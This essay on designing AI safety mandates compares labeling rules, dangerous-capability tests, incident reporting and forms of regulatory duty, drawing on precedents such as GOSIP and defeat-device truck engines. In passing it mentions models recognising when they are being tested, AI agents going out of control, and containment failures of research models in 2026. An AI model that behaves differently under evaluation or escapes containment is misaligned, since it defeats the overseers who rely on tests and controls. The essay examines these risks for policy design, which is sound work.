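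But labels are also supposed to protect people from deception, and a deceiver can remove the label or use a downloaded model that never adds one. If 50 of 1,000 AI-generated pictures were meant to deceive, and only those 50 had their labels removed, an official could report 95 percent compliance even though the mandate had failed for every deceptive picture. Those pictures might even become more convincing if viewers came to assume that unlabeled pictures were real.

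So a mandate is more likely to fail in a different way from OSI. Companies would adopt the official format, but the worst fakes would still circulate without it. Researchers could test this prediction by collecting known AI fakes from large websites two years after a mandate took effect. If most still had readable labels, the prediction would be too pessimistic. It would also be wrong if the main companies had ignored the official format and settled on another, as happened with OSI.

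### A mandated test for dangerous capabilities

Suppose a government requires every frontier model to pass an official test of its hacking skills before release. Developers would almost certainly run the test if they could not sell the model otherwise.

The test could underestimate what a model can do. Scores can depend heavily on the testing setup, as they did on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, and developers have little reason to look for the setup that produces the highest score when a high score means more safeguards or a delay. Abilities can also appear after the test. Manheim and colleagues recall that people thought early language models could not carry out projects with many steps, until programmers wrote AutoGPT in 2023, a program that ran a model repeatedly and fed the model's plans back to it. Testing the model alone would have missed this ability.

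*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a NIST platform announced in July 2026 grades models on exclusive data. Keeping the questions secret should make it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but it does not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested or ensure that the testers try hard enough.

A fixed test that developers ran themselves would therefore probably fail through gaming or obsolescence. Independent testers who could change the tasks and tools would be much more likely to succeed. Outside experts could check this prediction by spending several weeks trying to elicit stronger capabilities from ten models that had passed a fixed official test. If they found that nine or ten were below the danger threshold, the test would have worked better than predicted. If developers mostly avoided the test through exemptions, or took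 it and kept releasing models that failed, the mandate would have lost to industry practice much as GOSIP did.

### A duty to report incidents

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that cover incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), and the EU also requires incident reports. The US federal government has so far relied on advice. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling and reporting AI agents that go out of control (Townsend, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, 2026).

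A reporting duty avoids most of what went wrong with OSI. It does not depend on how many other companies comply, and it does not go out of date every time a model changes. Writing a report also costs far less than delaying a release, and OpenAI has asked for a common way to do it. If an incident affects another company, that company can report it too, which makes it risky for the developer not to report it.

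Incident reporting is more likely than not to succeed for serious incidents that affect outsiders. Reporting of accidents that stay inside the company will be less complete, because only employees may know about them and managers can persuade themselves that an event was too minor to report. Different deadlines and definitions are a nuisance for companies and make incidents harder to count across countries. A shared form would help with both problems, and developers would have good reason to use it.

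Regulators could test this prediction by publishing how many reports they receive and comparing them with incidents that victims, journalists or former employees later reveal. If developers had reported more than about a third of the serious ones late or not at all, the reporting duty would have failed as well.

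## Ways to write an AI safety mandate

A fixed official hacking test would probably fail through gaming or obsolescence, but a government that wants developers to test for hacking skills can write the duty in other ways. There are four main forms:

- A *named protocol* specifies the test itself, including its tasks, tools, effort and scoring.
- An *outcome rule* states a result that the developer must achieve and leaves the method open. Lawyers call this a performance standard. A limit on a factory's emissions is an example.
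- A *publish-and-follow rule* makes each developer write down its own method and keep to it, as California's SB 53 does.
- *Adoption by reference* makes an outside body's standard compulsory by citing it in the rule. Most American states did this with the boiler code.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places requirements on a scale from specific rules to general principles. Specific rules give developers more certainty than general principles and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they are less adaptable, go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking.

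### One duty in four drafts

Here is a duty to test models for help with cyberattacks, written in each form. The test and the industry standard are hypothetical.

- *Named protocol:* "Before release, the developer must run the National Cyber Test, version 1, which has 200 tasks and allows one attempt at each. If the model completes more than half, the developer must add the safeguards in Annex A."
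- *Outcome rule:* "A developer must not release a model that would enable a person with ordinary programming skills to break into a well-protected network."
- *Publish-and-follow rule:* "A developer must publish how it tests models for help with cyberattacks and which results would lead it to add safeguards, and must do what it has published."
- *Adoption by reference:* "A developer must test its models, and add safeguards, in accordance with the 2027 edition of the Frontier Testing Standard."

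Suppose a new model completes 35 percent of the official tasks under the official conditions, but 70 percent with better software and more attempts. Under the named protocol, the developer can release it without safeguards. Under the outcome rule, that release may be illegal, but the regulator would have to show that an ordinary programmer could use the model to break in. Under the publish-and-follow rule, whether the release is legal depends on which test conditions the developer promised to use. Under adoption by reference, it depends on how much testing effort the standard's committee decided to require.

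| Form | How it would age | How a developer could evade it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named protocol | Quickly, as models and attack tools change | Train the model on similar tasks | Anyone able to run the test |
| Outcome rule | Slowly, because the wording still fits new kinds of attack | Avoid looking hard, then dispute what "ordinary" or "well-protected" means | Skilled attackers working for the regulator, and then a court |
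| Publish-and-follow rule | As fast as the company lets it | Promise little, or rewrite the promise before breaking it | Employees, and outsiders who can see the test logs |
| Adoption by reference | Steadily, until the regulator cites a newer edition | Influence the committee | Laboratories that know the standard |

The outcome rule stays useful longest, but the regulator still has to choose a way to measure the outcome, and developers can then optimize for that measurement, as they could with a named protocol. This happened with American truck engines in the 1990s, two decades before the Volkswagen scandal. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, the official test ran each engine at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. Manufacturers programmed their engines to pass the test but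 to save fuel on long drives, where they polluted more. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* estimates that the engines emitted more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, then a record for the Environmental Protection Agency.

An outcome rule can also achieve its one goal at the expense of others. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* gives the example of medicine bottles designed so that children could not open them. Many adults struggled to open them too, so they left the caps off, which made poisoning more likely. Similarly, a rule against helping hackers could lead developers to make models that refuse to help a hospital's own staff find flaws in its network. The regulator eventually required child-resistant bottles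 that adults could open, and a cyber rule could likewise explicitly protect defensive uses.

The government can make a publish-and-follow rule stricter without choosing a method. The law could require each framework to state how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use and how much the company will spend on the test. That would make promises easier to check and harder to reinterpret. California has not yet settled how detailed these frameworks should be, and Ziosi and co-authors expect in a Carnegie report that early choices like this one will shape the state's approach for years.

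Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with general principles, having regulators and outsiders closely watch how developers apply them, and adding specific rules over time. They say this advice assumes, among other things, that many safety practices are still new and that regulators are better at judging a company's methods than at writing detailed rules. If a regulator can't judge the methods either, a general principle leaves the company free to do what it likes, so they also call for governments to build expertise urgently. Their advice need not apply equally to every duty. For example, a deadline for reporting incidents can be specific from the start because regulators already know what they want to receive.

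### What the US government changed after the 1990s

The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires US federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, which have open membership and a right of appeal, unless this would be illegal or "otherwise impractical". The head of an agency that uses other standards must explain why to the White House budget office, OMB. President Clinton signed the act on 7 March 1996, according to EPA's *Summary of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act*.

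The policy was older than the Act. OMB (1998) traces it to at least the October 1993 version of Circular A-119, the office's instructions to agencies on standards, issued when GOSIP was still compulsory. So the Act was not simply a reaction to the failure of OSI, but it did help clear away old mandates. Between May 1996 and November 1998, NIST withdrew more than 60 of its federal computing standards, including the successor to GOSIP and a standard for the rectangular holes in punched cards that had been in force since 1971. NIST's *Withdrawn FIPS Listed by Number* explains that many of the withdrawn standards had copied industry standards but had not been updated to match later revisions, and that the government no longer needed to mandate duplicates.

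The Act would not by itself have prevented GOSIP, because OSI came from formal international bodies and a preference for consensus standards would have favoured it. The current version of the circular, OMB (2016), would have been more useful, because agencies following it consider how widely the market uses a standard and whether they can enforce it. OSI would have done badly on both in 1988. Under the circular, agencies should also favour standards that state results over those that prescribe designs, and review the standards they cite every three to five years.

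Federal regulations contain about 6,000 references to private-sector standards, according to Standards Portal's *U.S. Regulators (Government)*. Reczek (2025) counts only 83 government standards that agencies use instead of consensus standards in *Twenty-Eighth Annual Report on Federal Agency Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*. That count excludes the Defense Department and NASA, which report differently, and cases where no similar consensus standard existed.

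Most tests for dangerous AI abilities belong to that last group. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, the circular allows an agency to write its own, use a standard from another source or ask a standards organisation to develop one. The law therefore does not stop an American regulator from writing a hacking test, but it would push the regulator to adopt a good industry test as soon as one appeared.

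### When the regulated write the rule

The obvious objection to adopting industry standards is that companies would be writing their own rules. They have the most money at stake and employ most of the experts. Consensus bodies are supposed to prevent any single interest from dominating, but a campaign group with two employees cannot attend every committee meeting. Reading the standards also costs money. NTIA calculated that the AI-related standards people had cited to it cost more than $1,700 in total. At least one draft was available only to members of the international standards body or people with access through a national standards body.

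This objection applies even more strongly to a publish-and-follow rule, because each company writes its rule alone. A committee at least includes competitors, who may object to a standard that suits only one of them. But a government that excludes companies may write a test that does not work, since developers know the most about how to run their models.

The circular suggests a compromise: it leaves agencies the power to decide how much risk is acceptable and encourages them to use consensus standards for test methods. A committee could then design the hacking test, and the regulator could set the limit. OMB also advises that measurement and test methods usually need less scrutiny than more subjective standards.

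That advice is risky for AI, because the method can determine the result. Suppose the regulator requires safeguards for any model that completes more than 50 percent of the tasks, and a model has a 20 percent chance of completing any task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, it completes about 20 percent and needs no safeguards. With ten independent attempts, its chance of failing a task every time is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, so it completes about 89 percent and needs safeguards. A committee that chose the number of attempts would in effect choose the limit, so the regulator should set the minimum effort as well.

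The regulator can also prepare its own specification in case the industry's is inadequate. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has done this several times. Reczek's examples include its rules for bunk beds, which go beyond the industry standard to stop children from getting trapped, and its rules for candles with lead in their wicks. For the candles, the commission found the voluntary standard technically unsound and doubted that companies would follow it. For a 2024 rule on labels for small batteries, its staff assessed 14 existing standards and foreign rules. None met the law's requirements alone, so the commission wrote a variation on them.

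A fallback gives companies a reason to finish their standard on time and not to weaken it too much. But the threat works only if the regulator could write a usable test. That is feasible for bunk beds, which change slowly and have gaps an inspector can measure. A fallback for hacking tests would need constant work by people whom AI companies also want to hire, and it might be out of date when the regulator needed it.

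### Official software and expiry dates

Governments could issue a test as working software instead of a document. Everyone would then run the same tasks in the same way, and a small company would not have to interpret hundreds of pages. Free software similarly helped TCP/IP spread. Inspect, the British testing toolkit, would be a natural starting point.

A government can also test the software itself. NTIA points to NIST's tests of commercial face recognition, which began in 2002. NIST publishes the accuracy of each company's system, and has found that accuracy varied by race and gender in many systems. Buyers can compare the results because the same laboratory produced all of them.

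If everyone had to use the same official testing software, a flaw in it could lead them all to make the same mistake. For example, if the software discarded a model's reasoning after each step, as the ARC-AGI-3 harness once did, every model might look less capable than it was. A rule could reduce this risk by treating the official score as a minimum and counting any higher score that the developer or an outside tester obtained. The outside tester matters more because the developer has less reason to seek a high score, which would bring it extra duties.

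Tests also need replacing, and a review every three to five years is far too slow for AI. Scores for OpenAI's models on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 rose about ninefold in four months. An official test could instead expire after a year unless the regulator renewed it, which would force somebody to check whether it still worked. Manheim and colleagues would give that job to their proposed standards board.

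However, a replacement test may be late, as Europe's standards for high-risk AI systems were. If the whole duty expired with the old test, companies would have an incentive to delay its replacement. It would be safer to let only the technical specification expire and keep a general duty in force. Frequent revision also gives companies more chances to lobby and makes scores harder to compare from year to year, though testers could keep some old tasks for comparison. For uncontroversial updates, the circular already suggests using a direct final rule, which is faster because it skips the usual proposal stage if nobody objects.

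A mandate can also set deadlines for regulators. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a maximum period for the federal review of new models. When that period ended, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to restrict it. If officials repeatedly failed to report on their work, the programme would expire or go back to Congress for renewal.

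A time limit on government reviews would protect developers from a queue like the one for encryption modules. But it could let a dangerous model through because a reviewer was ill or the developer answered questions slowly. Pausing the limit while the government waits for information would deal with slow answers, but an understaffed office would still have to review some models badly or not at all.

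### Who sets the test and who judges

Liu's article for the Federation of American Scientists criticised Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA's director both set the secret hacking test and judge models by it. Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models and that the agencies make the final decision. The centres do not depend on developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work. Liu concedes that another layer would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff.

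According to the think tank IAPS, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser about both the threshold and individual models. NIST also gives input on the threshold, and the cybersecurity agency CISA on the models. These consultations may catch some errors, but the people consulted cannot overrule the director, and all of them work for the same administration.

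The proposed assessors would not be fully independent either. They work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to resist pressure from a developer, but less so to tell the NSA that its test was bad. An assessor funded from elsewhere would solve that problem but might lack the clearance to see the test.

Governments could also accredit private assessors, as they do for encryption modules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends safeguards from older kinds of auditing: a public register of conflicts of interest, a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits, and limits on what else the auditor can sell to that company. These precautions are sensible, but they would shrink an already small pool of potential auditors. Many of the best-qualified people own shares in AI companies. Excluding all of them might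 leave too few auditors, but admitting them freely would let some judge companies in which they have a financial stake.

Who hires the assessor also matters. Under the Common Criteria, the seller hired the laboratory. A regulator could instead assign the assessor and pay it from a charge on all large developers, so that a company could not switch to a more lenient one. This would remove price competition among assessors, and companies would have to entrust valuable secrets to an assessor they had not chosen. Those drawbacks are probably acceptable for a test of dangerous abilities.

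### Secret questions and public rules

The executive order's framework keeps much more secret than the questions in a hacking test, which there are good reasons to withhold. The framework itself was still unpublished on 13 October 2026, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts this with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where some combination of published criteria, public comment and records lets courts and outside experts review what officials did.

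The two kinds of secrecy can be separated, as they are in a school exam, where students know the syllabus and pass mark in advance but not the questions. De Mooy suggests a similar approach for AI, based on export controls. For decades the US government published the encryption key length or computer performance that brought a product under the rules, but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and keep the test tasks secret. A developer that disagreed with the result would get written reasons and could appeal to a different authority.

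Keeping test tasks secret still makes mistakes in them harder to find. If a software error makes a task impossible, nobody outside the testing team can point this out. The government could publish old tasks when it replaces them, unless they would help attackers, and let cleared outsiders inspect the current ones.

### The duty redrafted

A combined version of the cyber duty might read:

1. A developer must not release a model that would enable a person with ordinary programming skills to break into a well-protected network.
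2. Before release, an assessor chosen by the regulator must test the model under the current specification. The regulator may cite an industry standard or write its own. Each specification expires after 12 months.
3. The regulator publishes the limit and the minimum effort. The highest score that the developer or the assessor obtains is the one that counts.
4. The assessor keeps the current tasks secret and publishes old ones when this is safe.
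5. The developer receives written reasons and may appeal to a different authority.

The model that scored 35 percent under the official conditions would probably need safeguards under this version, because the assessor would look for the conditions that produced 70 percent. If the specification expired before its replacement was ready, clause 1 would still apply, though the regulator would have to prove a violation without an agreed test.

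This draft is more expensive than any of the four simple ones, and it depends on finding good assessors. A state with few specialists might do better with a detailed publish-and-follow rule and the right to inspect test logs. The draft also applies only from release, so it would not have covered the research models that caused OpenAI's containment failures in 2026. To cover such models, the government would need a separate duty during training, with inspectors who could see how the company contained them.
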